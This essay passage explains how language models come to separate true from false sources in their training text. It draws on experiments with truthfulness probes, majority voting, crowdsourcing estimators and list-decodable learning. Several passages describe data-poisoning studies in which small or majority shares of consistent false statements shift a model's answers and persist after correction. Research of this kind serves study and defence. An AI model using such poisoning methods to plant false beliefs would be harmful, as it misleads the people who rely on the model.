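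If a web-trained model also holds both answers, a little further training might change which one it gives. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-following model, using the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful responses to other, factually unrelated questions from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. Training on a fifth of the dataset worked about as well as training on four fifths. Training on two ordinary question sets, which mostly lack popular wrong answers, didn't help.

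Some of the gain may come from how people wrote the questions. The researchers point out that many contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right. On a different collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which could easily be chance with 83 questions. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, a much clearer effect. So Alpaca may have been easier to move towards an unreliable group than towards a reliable one, at least from where it started.

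### What one hidden bit is worth

Joshi and colleagues' model can use the speaker's name. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the names, so the first statement in a document is the only clue to whether the second is true. Each document has the form x, y, x′, y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are answers, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability r, both answers are true. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from K possible answers. Each document therefore has a single hidden bit that records whether its answers are true or random.

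Take a model that has memorised the true answer for every subject. If it can tell that a document is true, predicting y′ costs it nothing. If it can tell that a document is random, y′ costs log K, since all K answers are equally likely. The average penalty is

(1 − r) log K

A model that ignores the first answer has to use the same probabilities for both kinds of document. When K is large, its best choice is about r for the true answer and (1 − r)/K for each of the others. True documents then cost −log r, and random ones cost log K − log(1 − r), for an average of

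(1 − r) log K − r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The difference between the two averages is H(r), the binary entropy that earlier measured the uncertainty about a lying witness. It is largest, at 1 bit, when half the documents are true. (The result is exact only as K grows, because a random draw occasionally hits the true answer. With 512 answers and r = 0.5, the saving is 0.99 bits.)

The model can recover the bit by comparing y with the answer it has memorised for x. If they match, the document is almost certainly true, because a random draw would match only one time in 512. So the model must learn the facts before it can tell which documents are true.

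### Facts first, then truth

In experiments where 99% of the documents were true, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model memorised the facts after about 1,000 training batches but did not separate true documents from random ones until about 7,500. Between those points, the model gave the true second answer a probability close to 1 even when the first answer was wrong. In random documents, that probability began to fall at about the time the probe began to work. Learning to tell true documents from false ones therefore made the model less likely to give a true answer after a false one.

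The delay may be partly because using the hidden bit lowers the loss much less than memorising the facts does. With 512 possible answers, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 9 bits on the second answer. Memorising the facts reduces this to about 0.17 bits, and using the hidden bit removes only another 0.08. When the researchers raised the share of true documents, the separation took longer to appear. It still appeared at 99.9%, where using the hidden bit lowers the loss by about 0.01 bits, but it never appeared at 100%. Ravfogel and colleagues don't yet have a theory that predicts the timing.

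They did work out how a one-layer model can use the bit. The model combines one vector for the subject with another for the answer it has just read. If the answer is the memorised one, the two largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than they otherwise would. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever else is in the shorter one, including the model's prediction for the next subject. The model is therefore more confident after a true answer than after a false one. In this model, a linear probe can separate the two cases only after the normalisation step.

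Small transformers went through the same stages when trained on English sentences that again paired true statements with true ones and false with false. The stages overlap in Pythia, a family of models trained on web text, whose developers released copies saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the 6.9-billion-parameter version a passage that was either entirely true or entirely false, followed by factual statements to complete.

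| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false text | Probe score (chance is 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Here the model starts to react to false text long before it has finished learning facts. The researchers suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout training on web text. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, so larger models may use a different mechanism from the one-layer model.

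They also tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences before the test sentence, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely. The model could behave this way without any general notion of truth. All the sentences were about languages, so it may only have learned that this text is wrong about which languages people speak.

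The researchers could partly undo the effect by shifting the model's activations by the average difference between those for true and false statements. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that such steering works with directions specific to one domain, but slightly worsens performance with a direction shared across domains. This is compatible with the Llama result, because the direction in that test came from a single kind of fact.

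### When false documents tell the same story

The derivation of H(r) assumes that false answers are random. Ravfogel and colleagues don't calculate what happens when all the false documents about a subject give the same false answer, but their argument is easy to extend to this case. The calculation below is for an ideal predictor, and no experiment has yet tested it in their setting.

Suppose the model has memorised both the true and the false answer for each subject. If it ignores the first answer in a document, it predicts the true answer to the second question with probability r and the false one with probability 1 − r, and its average penalty on the second answer is H(r). If it uses the first answer, which identifies the kind of document, it can predict the second with certainty. This lowers the penalty to zero, so the reduction is again H(r).

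| Average penalty for the second answer | Random false answers | One fixed false answer per subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring the hidden bit | H(r) + (1 − r) log K | H(r) |
| Using the hidden bit | (1 − r) log K | 0 |
| Saving | H(r) | H(r) |
| In true documents, using the bit | 0 | 0 |
| In false documents, using the bit | log K | 0 |

With 512 answers and equal numbers of true and false documents, learning the hidden bit lowers the penalty from about 5.5 bits to about 4.5 if the falsehoods are random, and from 1 bit to 0 if they are fixed. The reduction is 1 bit in both corpora, so the incentive to learn the hidden bit is the same, even though its meaning differs between them.

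When false answers are random, a model that has learned to tell true documents from false ones is confident about the answers in true documents and uncertain about those in false ones. Someone with no list of true answers could therefore identify the true documents by checking where the model predicts well. When false answers are fixed, the model is equally confident in both kinds of document. It has learned only which of two sets of answers a document uses, and its confidence doesn't show which set is true.

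The one-layer model's mechanism would also no longer be enough. It raises or lowers the model's confidence in the memorised answer, which is all that random falsehoods require. With fixed falsehoods, the model has to switch to a different answer and store that answer for every subject. It might therefore learn the bit later, or not at all if it is too small to hold both sets of answers. Joshi and colleagues' small transformer did manage something similar when the false meanings were fixed rules and two answers were available at once, but it could read the speaker's name.

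For the hidden bit to work this way, the false answers have to be predictable, but they don't have to be globally consistent. The rule that adds a mile to every distance would be enough, because a model that has learned it can predict false documents as easily as true ones.

The calculation changes again if there are several false worlds. Suppose half the documents are true, and each of the others describes one of eight false worlds, picked at random. Every question has a different answer in each of the nine worlds. Knowing only whether a document is true saves 1 bit on the second answer. Knowing which false world it describes saves another 1.5 bits on average. The model therefore gains more from telling the false worlds apart than from separating true from false, so the natural thing for it to represent is which of the nine worlds a document describes. The true world would stand out because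 it is more common, but a false world would stand out in the same way if it were the most common.

Clustering also reduces the number of bits needed to describe a mixed corpus, without favouring the truth. In the earlier example, Alice needed 200 bits for the two rules and another 1,000 to label her 1,000 answers. If the answers come in documents of ten that each follow a single rule, she needs only one label per document, and the total falls from 1,200 bits to 300. Half of the labels still refer to the false rule.

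### Which answers the researchers call true

Both groups had to decide what "true" would mean in an invented world. Joshi and colleagues chose the true meaning of each operator at random. In their four-speaker corpus, swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the researchers' notes would make A and B the liars while leaving the text and the trained model unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which speakers go together and extend that grouping to new cases, but it can't show that the model recognises truth. The grouping will track the truth only if truth is what those speakers have in common. The researchers say much the same about web-trained models, where nobody knows which features unite the truthful group or whether those features have anything to do with being right.

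Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer as the most common one, but in their corpus it is also the only predictable one, so their probe could be detecting either property. If the false documents instead gave one fixed answer and made up 70% of the corpus, that answer would be "true" by the same definition.

In a corpus with fixed false answers, the model needs the hidden bit to predict the text, so a probe trained on labelled examples should be able to find it. A high probe score would not show that the model treats either side as true, because the labels determine which side the probe calls true, and the probe would work equally well with them reversed. The results of methods without labels depend on the kind of falsehood in the corpus. Researchers could also add other cues that favour one side, such as a tag or a distinctive style. Reliable sources may be outnumbered as well as hard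 to identify.

Real sources also agree about most things. An astrologer and an astronomer will both say that Paris is the capital of France, so the first sentence of a document may not help a model tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues' truthful speakers share nearly all their beliefs across operators and disagree with the untruthful speakers about everything. With real authors, a model would have to learn which statements reveal something about the speaker and which other topics those statements bear on.

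### Speakers from another century

Old books are a natural example of a source whose false statements fit together. A writer in the 1880s would have been wrong by today's standards about many things, but other writers of the time would have made the same mistakes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report that training a model to use archaic names for birds can also lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Their explanation is that a model learns to simulate many kinds of character during its initial training, and that further training makes it favour the characters who would have written the new examples. A character who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and so would say that there are 38 states.

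This is the persona hypothesis on a larger scale, and it leaves open whether the model's internal representation of truth changes along with the character. Experiments on larger models have given conflicting results. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers. They included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of the real answer, so that the probes would not simply follow whatever answer the conversation called for.

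The researchers then replayed a conversation in which the model appears to praise the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general science questions was still 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's ratings switched depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect. The ratings seem to depend more on the role the model is playing than on the content it has read.

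Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less movement in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin and tested it on claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Further training on 300 answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time. But the period's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged.

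More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs in 62% of cases. The largest change, 0.28, came from training that made a model broadly malicious, although the researchers measured it on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities.

If the probes detected only which world the model was speaking for, the beliefs of Darwin's time should have scored close to 1 while the model was playing Darwin. They did not, so these models must keep some record of the modern answer that doesn't depend on the character, perhaps only because that answer is far more common in their training text. The choice of topic might explain the disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues. Modern text leaves little doubt about the aether, but it includes plenty of sincere writing on both sides about chakras and conscious machines. The position of the statements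 in the conversation is probably not the explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn.

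## When unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones

The obvious way to combine several sources' answers to a yes/no question is to take a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that the vote becomes more accurate as sources are added, provided each source is right more than half of the time and the sources err independently. If every source is right 60% of the time, a vote among three is right 65% of the time, a vote among eleven 75%, and a vote among 101 about 98%.

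Voting reduces accuracy when the sources are worse than chance. If each source is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three sources, 25% with eleven and about 2% with 101. Adding sources makes the result more predictable, but it improves accuracy only if each source is right more than half the time.

Copying can make a majority vote unreliable even if each source is better than chance. Suppose 10,000 websites are each right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves, but each has a 20% chance of copying one leading site instead. When the leading site is right, about 68% of the others are right too, and the vote succeeds. When it is wrong, the vote fails because only about 48% of the others are right: four fifths judged for themselves, and 60% of those were correct. The vote is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than the leading site alone.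 The majority can be right when the leading site is wrong only if fewer than one site in six copies it.

Sources can also share an error without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of witnesses who seem honest but are lying. Even jurors who vote in secret have heard the same witnesses, so their mistakes coincide. If we look only at trials with the same evidence, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But when that evidence is misleading, most jurors probably have a less than even chance of being right, and a larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Condorcet's assumptions that jurors err independently and are right more often than not are therefore hard to satisfy together.

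### How much a correlated vote is worth

Suppose each of N sources is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two sources' being right is ρ. The fraction of sources that are right then has variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why adding more language models to a vote may not help. The second factor is 1 for independent sources, so N correlated votes are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.4, nine sources are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than 2.5.

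Panels of language models seem to be about this correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of models grading other models' output was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, though a vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best model alone was right on 90.5%.

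Researchers can measure these correlations and allow for them when they have labelled cases, but a reader of an unlabelled corpus can't do so directly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures these correlations in the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and uses the result to choose how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse.

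### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A reader who knew which sources were reliable could give them more weight. A reader can learn a lot about which ones are reliable from the pattern of agreement between them, even without knowing any of the true answers.

Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Suppose one source is right with probability p and another with probability q, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. The product of their answers is +1 when they agree, which happens when both are right or both are wrong, and −1 when they disagree. Its average over many questions is

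pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The reader can measure this average by counting agreements. Call 2p − 1 a source's score, so that a perfect source scores 1, a coin-flipper 0 and a perfect liar −1. If three sources have scores a, b and c, the reader can measure ab, ac and bc, and then calculate

a² = (ab × ac) / bc

If the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4.

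| Pair of sources | Product if accuracies are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | Product if accuracies are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | How often they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.48 | 74% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | (−0.8) × (−0.4) = 0.32 | 66% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | (−0.6) × (−0.4) = 0.24 | 62% |

From the measured products, a² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first source's score is either 0.8 or −0.8. Either value determines the other two scores, which leaves two possible sets of accuracies, each the mirror image of the other.

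More sources and more questions don't help with that choice, because changing the sign of every score leaves every product the same. Counting how often the sources answer "yes" doesn't help either, because if "yes" is the true answer to 70% of questions in one solution, it is the true answer to 30% in the other, and both predict the same text. The reader would have to know the real proportion from somewhere else.

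This is a simple case of a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model gives each source a table of how often it reports each answer when a given answer is true. The key assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that sources err independently once the true answer is fixed. Dawid and Skene estimated the tables iteratively. One can start by treating the majority's answers as true, estimate each source's accuracy against them, vote again with more weight on the accurate sources, and repeat until the estimates settle. Later methods use triples of sources, as in the calculation above. One of them, FlyingSquid, needs no iterative fitting, according to *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources* (2022).

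These methods can succeed where voting fails. If three sources are right 90% of the time and 97 flip coins, a simple vote is right only about 60% of the time, because the random votes outweigh the reliable ones. But a coin-flipper agrees with every other source half of the time, so its score is zero and the method ignores it. A vote among the remaining three sources is right 97% of the time. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a similar example, in which most workers are spammers and Dawid and Skene's method still finds the true labels. It also warns that the method suffers more than voting does when its assumptions are wrong.

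### When most sources are worse than chance

Researchers usually choose between the mirror-image solutions by assuming that sources are mostly better than chance. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system for combining many rough labelling rules, and its error bound assumes that their average accuracy is above one half.

Suppose two sources are right 90% of the time and three are right 20% of the time. In the mirror image, the two are right 10% of the time and the three are right 80% of the time. Assuming that most sources beat chance selects the mirror image, where three of the five do. *Snorkel*'s assumption that sources beat chance on average also selects it, since the average accuracy is 48% in the true solution and 52% in the mirror image.

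A reader who uses the correct accuracies for the five sources can reverse the three bad sources' answers, weigh all five properly and be right 97% of the time. Using the mirror-image accuracies instead would reverse the reader's answer to every question, making the reader wrong 97% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 41% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's procedure would probably reach the same result if it started from a majority vote. Measured against the majority's answers, the three bad sources look 74% accurate and the two good ones about 50%, so the next round gives the bad sources more weight. Later rounds move further towards a solution in which true and false are swapped.

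As with a single witness, one anchor (here, a question with a known answer) would be almost enough to decide between the two solutions. It would shift the odds between them by a factor of about 34.

Copying causes a different problem. If the three bad sources are really one source under three names, they always agree, and a triple made up of them gives each a score of 1 or −1, as if it were always right or always wrong. One warning sign is that a good source's estimated accuracy changes with the triple used to calculate it. The estimate is 90% when the source is grouped with the other good source and one copy, but 74% when it is grouped with two copies. If the errors were independent, every triple containing that source would give the same figure.

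### Scattered and united majorities

As with random errors, a false majority does far less damage when its members disagree with each other. Suppose 100 sources answer questions that each have 100 possible answers. Ten are honest and always right, and the other 90 are always wrong.

| How the 90 false sources answer | Groups that keep agreeing | Result of a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each picks its own wrong answer at random | One group of 10 | The true answer nearly always wins, with 10 votes against a handful |
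| Nine groups of 10 each repeat their own false story | Ten groups of 10 | A ten-way tie |
| All 90 repeat one false story | One group of 90 and one of 10 | The false answer wins by 90 to 10 |

In every row, 90% of the statements are false. In the first row, two false sources agree on about 1% of questions while any two honest ones always agree, so the honest group stands out even though it is a tenth of the total. In the last row, the false sources agree with each other, so agreement points to the wrong group.

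Krestnikov's experiments show the same contrast in trained models. When 80% of the training solutions were wrong, the models ranked the correct solution above a sampled wrong one in 76% of pairs if the errors were random, but in about 10% if the errors all followed a single rule. However, the two experiments used different corpora and model sizes.

A reader who doesn't trust votes and only wants to list the stories that might be true ends up with ten candidates in the middle row of the table but two in the last. When the false sources all tell the same story, a vote is more misleading, but the list of candidates is shorter.

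### A short list instead of a single answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed this idea into a general theory. A learner receives a large set of data points, of which an unknown fraction α are honest. The rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose to mislead the learner.

The task can be impossible even if half of the data is honest. Suppose 500 measurements cluster around 10, and another 500, with exactly the same spread, cluster around 15. No calculation on the 1,000 numbers can show which cluster is honest. But a learner that is allowed two answers can give 10 and 15, and one of them will be close. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce a short list of answers guaranteed to include at least one accurate answer.

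The list has to grow as α, the honest fraction of the data, falls. When a fifth of the data is honest, an adversary can add four fake clusters that look just like the honest one, so the list needs at least five entries. It doesn't need many more. Each candidate must account for a fifth of the data, since the honest data would do so if that candidate were right. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each one's share lies closer to it than to any other candidate. These halves don't overlap, and each contains at least a tenth of the data, so the list can hold at most ten candidates. In general, the limit is about 2/α.

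An adversary can hide fake points among the honest ones, but those points can't move the average far. Points that would move it far have to look different from the honest ones, so the algorithm can put them in a separate cluster.

These guarantees require assumptions about the honest data. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues assume that the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. The best answer on the list is then within roughly σ/√α of the truth. When the honest data follows a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction, newer algorithms reduce the error to about √log(1/α) standard deviations, with a list of length proportional to 1/α. As the honest fraction α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the first error bound rises from 3.2 to 32 standard deviations and the second only from 1.5 to 2.6, ignoring constant factors.

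No algorithm can do much better with a list of that kind of length, but a longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that reaching an error of ε takes a list whose length is

exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²))

where Θ means that the upper and lower limits match up to a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of ten would become a list of 10,000. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Their efficient algorithm, however, needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list.

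Statements in a corpus don't form a bell curve around the truth, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. The two-cluster example still applies, because it depends only on the honest and false data having the same shape.

### Choosing from the list with a few verified answers

Charikar and colleagues also studied what they call semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a few data points that someone has checked. About log m verified points should be enough to choose among m candidates. For example, if there are 1,000 candidate worlds and each verified answer rules out half of those left, ten answers will leave one. The choice of which facts to check matters, because an answer on which all the candidates agree rules out none of them.

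Conversely, if k verified points are enough to solve a problem, a learner with none can draw random groups of k points from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each group. If a fifth of the data is reliable and k = 3, one group in 125 will be entirely reliable on average, so a list of a few hundred answers will very likely contain a good one.

For the normally distributed data in Chen and colleagues' theorem, about log L/ε² trusted points are enough to pick an accurate answer from a list of length L, regardless of the number of dimensions. A learner with only trusted data would need more points for every added dimension, so the untrusted data supplies most of the information, even though most of that data may be false.

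*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) applies the approach to hired workers who label examples, most of whom may be colluding to give wrong labels. In a simplified case, 20 of 100 workers are honest and never make mistakes, and the other 80 can answer as they like. If more than 80 workers agree on a label, at least one of them must be honest, so the label is right. If 80 or fewer agree, the researcher asks a trusted expert and dismisses everyone who gave the wrong label. That removes at least 20 hostile workers each time, so four questions to the expert are enough to remove all of them.

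The actual theorem allows the honest workers to make some mistakes, though not many. When 80% of workers are hostile, the rest must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on every example. The number of questions for the expert stays constant however many examples the workers label. Zeng and Shen mention a milder real case of a false majority without any hostility. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, more than 60% of respondents confidently say that it is. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

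### Which sources a language model learns to believe

A language model doesn't run any of these algorithms, but training can lead it to favour some sources over others. Li and colleagues found that when two biographies of an invented person conflicted, their models preferred the one in newspaper style to the one in novelistic style. They suggest that a model learns which features of a text show that it is likely to agree with other texts. News reports tend to agree with other texts more than novels do.

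To test this, they invented newspapers, so the model could have no prior information about their reliability. They divided the newspapers into groups A and B, which always contradicted each other, and began each newspaper's biographies with "According to" and its name. For some people, the corpus also contained biographies with no named source, which supported one group or the other. In one version, nine of these supported group A for every one that supported group B. The remaining people had only one biography from each group and none without a named source, so neither answer was more common. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these people.

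When the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. When they mostly supported group A, the model favoured group A's claims about the other people too. The same thing happened when every biography named the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference developed fully after about ten passes through the data.

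The researchers could overturn the preference for newspaper style in the same way. It disappeared when the rest of the text supported both styles equally, and it reversed when the support was nine to one for the novels. The model's preference therefore depended on which style the rest of the text supported.

This tendency is sensible when errors are scattered, because reliable sources are then the ones that other texts tend to match. If most sources are false and agree with each other, it should lead the model to treat them as reliable, even on questions that only one of them has answered. The facts in Li and colleagues' experiment were all invented, so a "reliable" newspaper was one whose claims matched the majority's.

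Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the related question of whether a model absorbs new statements more readily from a source that has been useful before. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text contained questions and answers about xyz, and definitions linking xyz to a famous person. Each definition started with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

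The researchers then trained the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on new definitions with the same tags but no questions or answers. When they later asked about the new names, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more. It had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, so the difference was in how it used them. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

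The effect also depended on details that shouldn't matter to a reader weighing sources. It appeared only when the famous person's name came last in the definition. And when asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why.

In another experiment, each tag marked a mix of true and false definitions. When the reliable tag was nearly always right, its occasional false definitions influenced the model more than the unreliable tag's true ones did. The model relied more on the tag than on the questions and answers it had read about the same name.

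In this experiment, the model learned which tag to rely on from the questions and answers. These were also just text, and if an unreliable majority had written them, the model would presumably have learned to rely on the other tag.

### How large a majority has to be

A model that has already been trained favors certain answers, so a false majority in new text may not be enough to change them. *Layer of Truth* tested this by further training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. The statements imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other styles. All the false statements about a given fact gave the same wrong answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck".

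When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Between a quarter and a third of replies matched neither answer, whatever the proportion of false statements. A model that matched only the frequencies in the new text would have given the false answer 50% of the time in the evenly split corpus, so earlier training seems to have weakened the effect of the false statements. Models often kept favoring the original answer for a long stretch of training and then switched quickly.

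False text can be a small part of a corpus and still be the majority on its own subject. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts reporting that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on a corpus in which the misleading posts made up 1.76% of the text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

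Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false answer carries over to decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, for example Berlin for France. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital, the models preferred the false city to the true one in 95.8–100% of cases. In a guessing game, a fixed program then tried to find the capital among eight cities by asking each model questions such as whether the capital of France was one of a given four. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

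The program can correct one wrong answer in each game, which explains some of the gap. But the smallest model also favoured the false side in only 42% of the individual questions that separated the two cities, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements. A thousand repetitions of one kind of sentence had led the model to favour the false side in almost every question phrased like that sentence, but in far fewer of the others.

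Later training on verified text repaired only some of the damage. In one experiment, researchers trained models on text in which false capitals had replaced the true ones, then on true statements. The models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they found it in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never read the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. Few of the corrected models' failures came from choosing the false capital, and their answers to the program's questions had become close to random. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the models still won 82.7% of games after correction.

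## Why text alone may not separate a consistent false world from the true one

The road from town A through B to C can serve as an example again. Half the documents in a corpus give the distances AB, BC and AC as 1, 2 and 3 miles, and the other half give them as 2, 4 and 6 miles. A reader who has never seen the road knows that one set must be wrong and wants to know which.

Half the writers in a corpus might say a road is 3 miles long while the other half say it is 6. The true length could be 3 miles, with half the writers doubling every distance, or 6 miles, with half of them halving every distance. The documents would be the same in either case, so no method of inferring the length from them is reliable in both.

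1. Call the short road W and the long road W′. Each is consistent, so either could be the real one.
2. If W is real and W′ is the lie, every possible corpus has the same probability as it would if W′ were real and W were the lie.
3. A learner's answer depends only on the corpus and on any random choices the learner makes. If it answers "3 miles" with probability q when the road is short, it also does so with probability q when the road is long.
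4. The learner is therefore wrong with probability 1 − q if the road is short and q if it is long. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

The corpus is equally probable whether the road is short or long, so reading it gives a learner no reason to favor either length. A learner that always answers "3 miles" is never wrong if the road is short and always wrong if it is long, while one that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in either case. A larger model would not help, because the argument applies to every learner, and neither would more text of the same kind. A reader who thought the short road four times as likely before reading the corpus should still think so afterwards.

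### What the argument assumes

Text alone fails to separate the two worlds only if they have equal shares of the corpus or the reader has no idea whether the majority is likely to be right. Suppose 70% of the documents describe the road as short. Either most writers are honest and the road is short, or most are wrong and it is long. A reader who thinks honest majorities are three times as common as honest minorities can put the odds at three to one that the road is short. But those odds come from beliefs about writers that she held before reading the corpus.

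Krestnikov's one exception, in which models favoured the correct answer over a single fixed false rule, may not meet this condition. Krestnikov altered only the first multiplication in each false solution and left the rest of the derivation correct. The remaining true arithmetic may have led models to favour the correct answer, although Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result.

The documents must also have no marks that the reader can connect with reliability. If every document that gives the longer distance is badly spelled, sorting by spelling produces the same two groups as sorting by distance. The spelling helps only if the reader has some reason to think that bad spellers are less accurate. Finally, she must have no independent evidence of the distance, such as her own measurement of the road.

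Real corpora are never perfectly symmetric. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any feature of the corpus. If a learner guesses which history is true from the corpus, its error rates under the two histories add up to at least 1 − d, so one is at least (1 − d)/2. If d is 0.1, the learner is wrong at least 45% of the time in one of the histories. But d usually grows with the corpus, because small differences between the histories' documents add up. With enough text, a reader could tell the histories apart if she knew which differences to expect from each.

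### Reversing every truth value

Reversing every statement does not produce a consistent false world. Let p be the true statement "the bridge is open" and q be the false statement "the ferry is running".

| Statement | Truth | Every value reversed | Every value reversed, "and" and "or" swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | true | false | false |
| q | false | true | true |
| not p | false | true | true |
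| p and q | false | true | false |
| p or q | true | false | true |

If the bridge is open but the ferry is not running, a liar who reverses the truth value of every statement asserts both "the bridge is open and the ferry is running" and "the bridge is not open". A reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the bridge or the ferry.

"p and q" is false whenever either part is false. After the reversal, it counts as true whenever either part does, so "and" behaves as "or" normally does, and "or" behaves like "and". If the liar also swaps the two words, the contradiction disappears and every ordinary inference works again. For example, a reader can infer q from "p or q" and "not p", which matches the last column.

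This symmetry is called De Morgan duality, after the law that "not (p or q)" means the same as "(not p) and (not q)". It extends to other words if the liar also swaps "all" with "some" and changes "if p then q" to "q, but not p".

The reader therefore can't use logic to tell whether the swapped corpus is an honest account of a town where the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, or a thorough lie about a town where the bridge is open and the ferry isn't running. Or the writers may use "open" to mean closed and "running" to mean not running, in which case everything they wrote is true.

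### False, or true in other words?

The doubled road has the same ambiguity. People whose mile is half the usual length would honestly write that the road is 6 miles long. Whether their documents are false depends on what they mean by "mile".

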